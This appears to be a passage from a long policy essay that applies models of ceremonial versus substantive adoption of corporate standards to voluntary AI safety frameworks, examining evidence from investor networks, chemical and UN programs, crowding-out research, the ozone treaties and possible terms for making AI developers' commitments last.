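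Haack and Schoeneborn also found that switching from leniency to scrutiny can be the best sequence even if scrutiny turns very few ceremonial adopters into substantive ones. The lenient period already produces some substantive adopters, and scrutiny can then keep them from slipping back. But the switch isn't best for every set of probabilities. If only 5 percent of ceremonial adopters became substantive in each transparent period, and 75 percent quit, the switch would produce 27 percent substantive adopters after ten periods, which is more than transparency from the start would produce but less than lasting opacity would.

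The 2021 paper adds that the motive for ceremonial adoption should be hypocritical, not opportunistic. Presumably a hypocritical company would rather live up to its claims than openly abandon them, while an opportunistic one drops them when they stop being useful. If so, the motive affects whether a ceremonial adopter moves to S or to N when it is scrutinized, and it may be hard to tell the two kinds of company apart beforehand.

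### When companies can leave cheaply

The second condition fails if companies can easily drop a commitment, as AI developers have done with some of theirs. Suppose 30 percent of substantive adopters quit in each transparent period, instead of 2 percent, and every other probability stays the same.

| Sequence over ten periods | Substantive adopters if 2% quit | Substantive adopters if 30% quit |
|---|---|---|
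| Transparency throughout | 17% | 6% |
| Opacity throughout | 34% | 34% |
| Opacity, then transparency | 43% | 13% |
| Transparency, then opacity | 23% | 22% |

The switch now does much worse than leaving the industry alone. An evaluation after one period would miss this, because the share of companies following the standard jumps from 19 to 32 percent in the period after scrutiny arrives. Then the new substantive adopters leave along with the old ones, and few non-adopters replace them.

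This can happen at quitting rates far below 30 percent. In the example, the switch loses its advantage over lasting opacity at ten periods once about 8 percent of substantive adopters quit in each transparent period.

Many companies keep the goodwill they earned from social and environmental commitments after abandoning them, according to research described on CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), a Columbia Law School site on corporate law. The post attributes this partly to disclosure rules, contracts and certification schemes that neither make commitments last nor reveal when a company has dropped one.

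### Who brings in the scrutiny

In the example, scrutiny simply arrives after five periods. In an earlier version of the model, *Exploring the Dynamics of Decoupling and Recoupling in Corporate Responsibility Standardization* (Haack, Martignoni and Schoeneborn, 2013), the industry brings it about. According to the University of Lausanne (2016), where Haack works, outsiders find it harder to tell which companies really follow the standard as more companies claim to. Companies that have paid for substantive adoption then get no credit for it, so they push for measures that would expose those that only claim to follow the standard.

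This is plausible, and Edible, the food company that wanted outsiders as partners, had a similar motive for openness. But when scrutiny arrives in the example, the industry has three times as many ceremonial adopters as substantive ones. If members vote on a standard's rules, the majority has a strong reason to keep them lenient. *Why Transparency May Not Be Best in Facilitating Corporate Responsibility* (Schoeneborn and Haack, 2017) also allows for a regulator to make the change, which avoids the vote but requires a regulator willing to act.

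The Lausanne summary advises campaigners to be careful about accusing companies of greenwashing while few companies in an industry follow a standard, but it is hard to know when they should stop being careful. With the original probabilities, introducing scrutiny after the third period produces 36 percent substantive adoption by the tenth, while waiting until after the eighth produces 49 percent. A company that hopes never to face scrutiny could therefore use the model every year to argue for more delay.

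### Investors who left when reporting became compulsory

The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a United Nations-supported network of investors, moved from lenient to stricter standards roughly as the model describes. It began in 2006 and let almost any investment firm join. At first, members could choose whether to report on their practices in a standard format. PRI published a draft of compulsory reporting standards in 2011 and introduced the final version in October 2013.

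*Why Do Investment Companies Abandon Sustainability?* (Zou 2023) compares 125 mutual fund companies that left PRI with 1,155 that stayed. Among all investment managers in the network, about ten more than usual left each month when the draft reporting standards came out, roughly two years before anyone had to report. After the final standards took effect, more than two extra managers left each month. PRI also introduced a compulsory membership fee in 2011, and departing members cited it more often than any other reason, so reporting can't explain all the exits.

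The companies that stayed were more likely to train staff in sustainable investment, check their own reports internally and make a specialized department head accountable for results. Scrutiny therefore seems to have driven out mostly ceremonial adopters, as the model would predict. By the end of 2021, only about 11 percent of the investment managers that had ever joined had left for reasons other than mergers or closures, which is encouraging for the second condition. But members did not have to get their reports audited, so some of those that stayed may have been ceremonial adopters that had learned how to complete the reporting form.

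Companies also seem to have faced little penalty for leaving. They seldom announced their departure, and many went on describing themselves as committed to sustainable investing. Zou found that investors did not withdraw money on average, and that from the second year more money flowed in as returns improved. Departing companies put more of their funds into industries such as tobacco, weapons and fossil fuels, which suggests that membership had constrained them.

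Two of Zou's findings don't fit a model with fixed probabilities. Companies left in anticipation of scrutiny, but companies in the model respond only to present conditions. If companies can anticipate the scrutiny, some will join under the lenient standards and leave before it begins, and others may never join. The risk of leaving also rose steeply after a company joined, peaked in the third year and then declined for several years. In a Markov chain, a company's chance of leaving a given state doesn't depend on how long it has been there. A mixture of ceremonial adopters who leave early and substantive ones who stay could explain the decline, though probably not the rise before it.

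### Other standards that tightened

The chemical industry made a similar change with less visible effect. In 2005, Responsible Care, its voluntary program on safety and pollution, began requiring members to get certified by an outside body. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

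These results fit the model poorly, but they don't refute it. Outsiders could already see chemical companies' emissions data, so certification may have revealed little new. The certifiers may also have been easy to satisfy. Either way, announcing a new check may not be enough to make an opaque industry transparent in the model's sense.

The United Nations Global Compact, a set of ten principles on human rights, labor, the environment and corruption, combines easy entry with a modest later requirement. A company joins by writing a letter and must then report on its progress every year. Rasche (2015), in *UN Global Compact Expels More Participants than New Participants Join*, counted 1,072 new participants in the first ten months of 2015 and 984 expulsions for failing to report. Easy entry clearly attracted companies, but many then failed to meet a basic reporting requirement. Most of those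 expelled were small or medium-sized and may have lacked the staff to write a report.

In *Why do U.S. public companies continue to join the UN global compact* (2020), Barrese, Phillips and Shoaf tested the bait-and-switch idea on the Compact's American members and reported support for its conditions. They stressed that companies need to learn how to put the principles into practice. But a study of members can't show how the same companies would have behaved if the Compact had been strict from the start, which is the model's central comparison.

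Other research on the Compact suggests that the same probabilities won't fit every company. *Which Firms Leave Multi-stakeholder Initiatives?* (2020) examined 15,853 current and former business participants and found that smaller companies left more often than large or listed ones, and late joiners more often than early ones. If a lenient period mainly attracts late joiners, the companies it adds may be the least likely to stay. *Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?* found that privately held companies had significantly fewer harmful incidents after joining, while listed companies did not. This is a little surprising because listed companies usually have to disclose more.

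Some companies don't fit any of the model's three states. *Wait-and-see-ism as partial adoption of management practices* (Endenich, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) examines why so few large German companies adopted integrated reporting, which combines financial and sustainability information in one report. Many neither adopted it nor pretended to. They watched developments and made small preparations so they could adopt it quickly if they had to. The model would count these companies as non-adopters, but they might go straight to substantive adoption once a requirement became certain. A lenient period could therefore give them a reason to keep waiting.

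### What would test the model

Haack and Schoeneborn acknowledge that their transition probabilities need more empirical support and that nobody had yet checked the model's results against data. The model also leaves out relevant variables and treats adoption as an immediate choice between distinct states, although companies often implement policies gradually and at different speeds. Haack and Schoeneborn call for studies that follow industries over long periods and compare different cultures and types of business, such as companies that sell to consumers and those that sell to other businesses.

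A good test would follow the same companies for years before and after scrutiny began, including companies that never joined. It would need to cover several industries, including some where scrutiny was present from the start and others where it came later or never. Researchers could then estimate how often non-adopters move directly to substantive adoption, what ceremonial adopters do when scrutiny begins, and how many substantive adopters quit afterward. They would also have to separate the effect of scrutiny from the effects of other changes at the time, such as PRI's membership fee.

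The lenient period would be the hardest part to measure because, by definition, outsiders can't yet tell which companies follow the standard and which adopted it for show. Researchers would need confidential access, like the interviews with toy workers outside the factory gates, or internal records that companies opened later. Without such data, they couldn't tell whether a company was already following the standard when scrutiny arrived or started only under scrutiny.

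## The case for seeking weak AI commitments now

The model of leniency followed by scrutiny takes for granted that companies have a standard to adopt. Anyone who wants rules for AI has to decide something earlier, which is whether to accept a weak promise from the developers or hold out for a rule with penalties. Several people who helped to design the first AI safety frameworks favored taking the weak promise. Put together, their argument has four premises:

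1. Companies will agree to weak commitments at a time when nobody can get strong ones.
2. The weak commitments last until someone is able to enforce them.
3. Having them makes stronger rules more likely.
4. Enforcement begins before the harm that the rules should prevent.

A framework can do some good even if this plan fails, for instance by getting a company to build better safeguards this year. But all four premises must hold for the plan to lead to binding rules in time.

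### Advocates and critics

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out most of the plan in the same month that Anthropic published its policy. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and presented them as a first step that any concerned developer could take without waiting for others. It hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months, that outsiders would then compare and criticize the policies, and that regulators would eventually have tested practices to start from and experienced people to hire. Some readers feared that policymakers would treat these policies as a replacement for regulation, so in October METR edited the page to say that it did not intend them as one.

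Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the idea, defended it that month in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He expected the policies to make effective regulation more likely and said he would otherwise have had significant reservations. In the cases where he had argued for them, the most likely alternative seemed to be less action.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a similar case in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He thought people who disagreed about the danger could still agree on pausing under stated conditions, which would make well-enforced regulation easier to get. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her. He later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he summed up the original hope that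 companies' voluntary practices would be a floor for regulation if political will was strong. If it was weak, those practices might be the best anyone could get.

Critics objected from the start. A commenter on Christiano's essay argued that Anthropic had ignored established methods of managing risk and invented its own, and that lobbying governments to adopt its methods would create a perception of safety and support regulatory capture. In the comments on Karnofsky's 2026 post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that he and others had wanted to persuade policymakers directly that AI was advancing too fast, and would have asked for limits on the computing power used to train models. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had defended the old policy, wrote in the same discussion that its rationale had always depended heavily on regulation following, and that he now thought this extremely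 unlikely. He wrote this in February 2026, before the July break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to ask California for a stricter law.

### What was on offer in 2023

Weak commitments were available. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's since 2023. It is harder to show that stronger commitments were unavailable.

Karnofsky himself notes that the policies appeared when the prospects for aggressive regulation were roughly at their peak, a few months after Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and many others had first warned publicly of catastrophe. If so, advocates made a weak demand when a strong one had its best chance of success. They could not have known this at the time, and Karnofsky says that anyone extrapolating from 2023 would have expected a very different 2026. But a plan to take weak promises now and strengthen them later assumes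 that the political climate will not get much worse in the meantime.

Habryka also thinks the plan used up people and money that could have gone into a direct campaign. He guesses that about 60 percent of the AI safety field's talent and funding moved into building tests for dangerous capabilities and commitments based on them. Others in the discussion thought this estimate was too high. Karnofsky replied that he had seen almost no interest among policymakers in limiting the size of training runs, and more interest in conditional rules.

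California's experience supports Karnofsky, since Governor Newsom vetoed a broader safety bill before he signed SB 53. But policymakers' willingness to regulate depends partly on what AI companies tell them. One commenter complained that Anthropic's chief executive had dismissed the idea of a pause, and that the company then cited a lack of political will as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. A developer can't fairly treat the political climate as outside its control if its own statements help shape it.

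### Promises that lapsed before anyone could enforce them

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than eight weeks after California's duty to follow a published framework took effect on January 1, 2026. The promise had lasted 29 months without an outside enforcer, and California had just become a possible one. The law probably did not cause the reversal. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, before California had passed SB 53, and Anthropic had already said that its legal duties lay in a separate document.

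The rewrite took a year of work, which is some evidence that commitments last. Karnofsky says it is not remotely accurate that Anthropic can revise the policy at any time. The loss from rewriting a policy, *r* in the earlier calculation, therefore included months of argument inside the company as well as the few critical articles an outsider might count. A year of internal argument protects a promise against a whim, but critics of the rewrite pointed out that it doesn't protect against a settled change of mind among the people who run the company.

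The premise looks weaker still for companies that care less. Karnofsky, who advocates the plan, expects a developer that made its commitment only to look good to abandon it when keeping it would clearly start to hurt. If he is right, the ceremonial commitments that most need enforcement will not last until it arrives.

Some parts of the frameworks have lasted much better than others. METR's 2023 page listed five things a good policy should contain: the capabilities that would make it unsafe to continue, the protections needed, a way to test for danger, a commitment to pause if necessary, and a way for outsiders to check. Developers still publish thresholds and test results, and several laws now require them to. But they have mostly withdrawn or weakened their commitments to pause, which would have been the hardest to keep.

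A commitment that doesn't last can also do harm, because people plan around it. Habryka recalls that when people told him the United States had to beat China to powerful AI, he would answer that China could steal the models. They replied that Anthropic had committed to security that could withstand state-backed hackers, so such security must be feasible. Anthropic now says it can't commit to that level of security alone, and anyone who accepted the argument for racing because of that commitment was misled.

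### Whether weak measures crowd out strong ones

Crowding out happens when a weak or voluntary measure reduces the demand for a stronger one. The best experimental evidence comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how companies' voluntary environmental programs affected three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists reached through the conservation organization Audubon, and government officials. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

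This complicates the plan, because its advocates also wanted every company to join. Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top" in which competitors would copy its policy until such policies became an industry standard or informed the law. If Malhotra and colleagues are right, each company that joins makes it easier for legislators to require the practice but also makes them less inclined to require anything stricter. However, the experiments measured how people reacted to programs that researchers described to them, while real legislators also hear from lobbyists and read about accidents.

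*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains why companies would do this deliberately. In its model, citizens have to spend money and effort to organize for a law, so an industry can deter them by restraining itself just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile. As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose a pollution law would be worth $100 million to the residents of a state, and a campaign that was sure to win it would cost them $30 million. If companies do nothing, the residents campaign and end up $70 million better off. But if companies voluntarily make cuts worth $70 million to them, a campaign would gain the residents only another $30 million, which is what it would cost. They therefore don't campaign, and they are as well off as if they had won the law.

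That comforting result depends on the cuts being real and permanent. Suppose the companies reverse half of them two years later, leaving the residents with cuts worth $35 million. A new campaign would gain the residents another $65 million. But if the public has lost interest and campaigning now costs $70 million, nobody will start one, and the residents will be left with the $35 million. AI developers can reverse their promises fairly easily, so crowding out should be a greater worry with AI than in the original model.

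Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies reduced their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation rose, which they measured by membership in conservation groups. Membership might also reflect what local customers and employees want. But if the threat of a law sustains voluntary restraint, restraint should weaken when the threat recedes. AI developers' behavior since 2023 roughly fits this pattern. They made their strongest promises when regulation seemed likely and weakened them as governments turned toward competitiveness. After the July break-in brought subpoenas and talk of stricter laws, OpenAI and then Anthropic slowed down. But the break-in also showed them a real danger, which may be enough to explain why they slowed down.

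Voluntary measures may also delay a law without preventing it. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model how regulation, self-regulation and boycotts interact over time. They find that letting companies regulate themselves saves administrative costs but leads to delays. In an industry that changes slowly, the savings could be worth the delay.

The public still seems to want law. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favors regulation, found that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 American adults, about 43 percent thought AI rules proposed by the industry were mainly for the companies' benefit, and 9 percent thought they were mainly to protect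 the public. Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey experiment in seven countries in which citizens generally preferred public governance to self-regulation.

These results are reassuring but not conclusive, because they measure what people want now, while Malhotra and colleagues tested whether a voluntary program makes people want less than they otherwise would. If no company had ever published a framework, 75 percent of voters might have preferred required review. The voluntary programs also influenced officials, who are closer to the decision than voters.

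### Laws that require what companies already do

California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws that draw on the frameworks, so the voluntary policies did not prevent legislation. Karnofsky thinks that requiring developers to have a framework is a substantial part of the most promising legislation so far, but that no legislature has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. He finds that in the present political climate it is much easier to require practices that developers already follow than ones nobody follows yet.

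He concludes that companies should adopt more safety measures that don't slow them down, so that laws can gradually make them compulsory. This could add up to a good deal over time, but it would leave out any measure that is useful only because it slows a company down, such as holding back a dangerous model.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned that good compliance with a treaty may mean only that the treaty required little. The same warning applies to the frameworks and the laws that copied them. Even if twelve companies publish safety policies and follow them, they might not keep a promise to stop training. The plan relies on moving from the easy rule to the hard one, which would need much stronger enforcement.

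The more a weak commitment achieves by itself, the more crowding out advocates can accept. Suppose a strong law is worth 100, and a direct campaign has a 15 percent chance of winning it and gains nothing if it fails. The campaign is then worth 15 on average. A weak commitment worth 10 is certain if advocates ask for it. Taking it first is better if the strong law still has at least a 6 percent chance afterward. If the weak commitment is nearly all for show and worth only 2, that chance has to be at least 13 percent. These numbers are invented too, but the pattern holds generally. People who think the frameworks have already reduced risk can accept a lot of crowding out, but those who see them as mostly ceremonial can accept almost none.

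### The ozone treaties

The ozone treaties are an example of a weak agreement that quickly became strict. In March 1985, about twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They promised to cooperate on research and exchange information, but not to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that scientists suspected of destroying ozone. In September 1987, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a freeze on the main CFCs and then a 50% cut by the end of the century. The parties agreed in 1990 to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries brought their own deadline forward to 1996.

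The convention helped by giving its signatories a forum and a shared body of research. At Vienna they also asked for negotiations on a CFC protocol, if possible by 1987. The convention was clearly a research treaty rather than a solution, so it was unlikely to weaken demand for one.

Several other things happened between 1985 and 1987. Two months after the Vienna signing, British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, later played down the hole's role in the talks because nobody had yet proved what caused it, but it surely affected how the public saw the problem. A lawsuit had forced the US government to set a date for deciding whether to regulate CFCs at home, so American producers faced possible limits that their foreign competitors would escape. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international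 limits. It had worked on substitutes and could hope to sell them if rules created a market.

The protocol also had an enforcement tool that no AI framework has. Members had to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join meant losing customers and supplies. Few companies made the chemicals, and governments could define what they were banning far more precisely than anyone can define a dangerous AI capability.

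Climate diplomats used the same sequence with much less success. Countries signed a framework convention in 1992 and set binding targets in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. Fossil fuels had no cheap substitute then, and no large producer stood to gain from a ban. A weak first agreement seems to help when the conditions for a strong one are nearly in place, and AI developers lack most of those conditions. They do share one with the American CFC producers, since a company that faces rules at home has a reason to want its competitors to face them too.

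### Recoupling time and AI time

Rules adopted for show have usually taken about a decade to govern practice.

| Case | Rule adopted | Practice followed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact statements and Orme Dam | 1970 | 1981 | 11 |
| Funding formula at the post-communist agency | 1995 | 2005 | 10 |
| Codes of conduct for toy suppliers | Mid-1990s | Mostly by 2009 | About 14 |
| Human rights in the Helsinki Final Act | 1975 | 1986 to 1989, in part | 11 to 14 |

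These cases include only rules that succeeded. Many other ceremonial rules never became binding, so a new one can be expected to take longer than this on average, if it does at all. If AI frameworks followed the same pace from September 2023, they would become binding between about 2033 and 2037.

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching the capabilities behind its highest thresholds within two years. In November the company said it considered its threshold for AI research met. Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, but put about a 20 percent chance on AI surpassing every human expert before 2029. The plan might just have time to work at the historical pace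 if Erdil's median is right, but on Anthropic's view enforcement would come years too late.

AI commitments may become binding faster than the comparison suggests. SB 53 took effect little more than two years after the first framework, and the Dutch care providers improved their controls within about a year of an inspection. AI companies also change their staff and procedures faster than a dam-building agency does. But a law still has to be enforced, and by late 2026 no public penalty had resulted from any of the frameworks.

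Serious but limited accidents could speed up the move from weak commitments to binding ones, as the break-in at Hugging Face did by bringing in more than a dozen attorneys general. The ozone problem worsened over decades, so negotiators could begin with a half measure and correct it twice in five years. AI will allow the same approach only if the first large accident is small enough to recover from. It would be unwise to plan on that, but having the frameworks in place beforehand would help people respond.

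### Commitments designed to harden

Some of these weaknesses depend on how a commitment is written, and advocates could ask for terms that make it more likely to last or become stricter. But companies will resist the most effective terms, so asking for them gives up some of the advantage of asking for little.

A commitment can include a date on which the parties must review it. The Vienna signatories' target of 1987 gave their diplomats a date to work toward, and the Montreal Protocol requires an assessment of its controls at least every four years. Companies also tend to finish work when a deadline approaches, as several did after promising to publish frameworks before the summit in France. But a review can weaken a rule as easily as strengthen it. A review of the 2023 AI promises in early 2026, for example, would have taken place in a much less favorable climate. Advocates could ask that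 a stricter version take effect automatically unless the parties agree otherwise, but a company that still controls its own text could remove that clause before the date.

Advocates could also ask for an outsider with the right to enforce the commitment or block changes to it. Such a right probably does more than any other term to make a commitment last. In 2023, Christiano thought Anthropic's process for changing its policy, which involved publication and board approval, was much better than nothing, but he would have preferred effective independent oversight. OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general has since shown that a developer will accept some outside enforcement when it wants something in return.

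A serious objection is that a company would be more tempted to avoid declaring a threshold crossed if it couldn't amend the rule. That temptation already existed under Anthropic's old policy. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. The outsider would therefore also need a say in whether a model had crossed the threshold. Staff may also follow the letter of a rule they consider unreasonable while ignoring its purpose. Karnofsky concludes that the best goals are ambitious but achievable. That is sensible advice for a company, though it rules out asking for protections that might be necessary but that nobody yet knows how to provide.

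Advance notice of revisions is a smaller request. In its original list, METR asked that changes not happen "in a rushed or opaque way". Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with the previous text for most of the recent versions of its policy, but it lists none for version 3.0, which changed the most, though a comparison of two such different documents might have been unreadable. Two months' notice, as suggested earlier, would give critics a chance to object before the decision. Because notice doesn't forbid any change, it would also fit Karnofsky's wish that people judge revisions on their merits, but a company could hear the objections and still do what it had planned. Notice also has to allow exceptions for urgent changes, and the company would probably decide what was urgent.

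Commitments can also depend on what competitors do. A sample clause on METR's 2023 page let a developer continue past its limits if others' progress was unacceptably dangerous and the developer had exhausted other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Few executives would want to sign that statement, so the clause discourages developers from using the exception casually.

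Karnofsky now thinks the clause assumed too much about what tests can reveal. A company with test results as ambiguous as Anthropic's on biological weapons can honestly decline to call its work unsafe and continue it. He also doubts that anyone would have been alarmed if Anthropic had invoked its exception.

The Montreal Protocol used the opposite kind of condition. It would take effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it restricted. Each country could therefore sign without fear of being among the few to make cuts. AI developers could similarly promise strong safeguards that begin when enough of their competitors have made the same promise. A company that believes it is racing only because the others are should find this easy to sign, and a refusal would suggest that it has other reasons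 to race. But one important developer could keep the promise from ever taking effect by staying out, and the others have nothing like the protocol's trade ban to use against it. If the threshold were low enough to be met without that developer, the companies that signed would still be racing against it. An agreement among competitors to hold back products could also break antitrust law, so they might need a government's permission.
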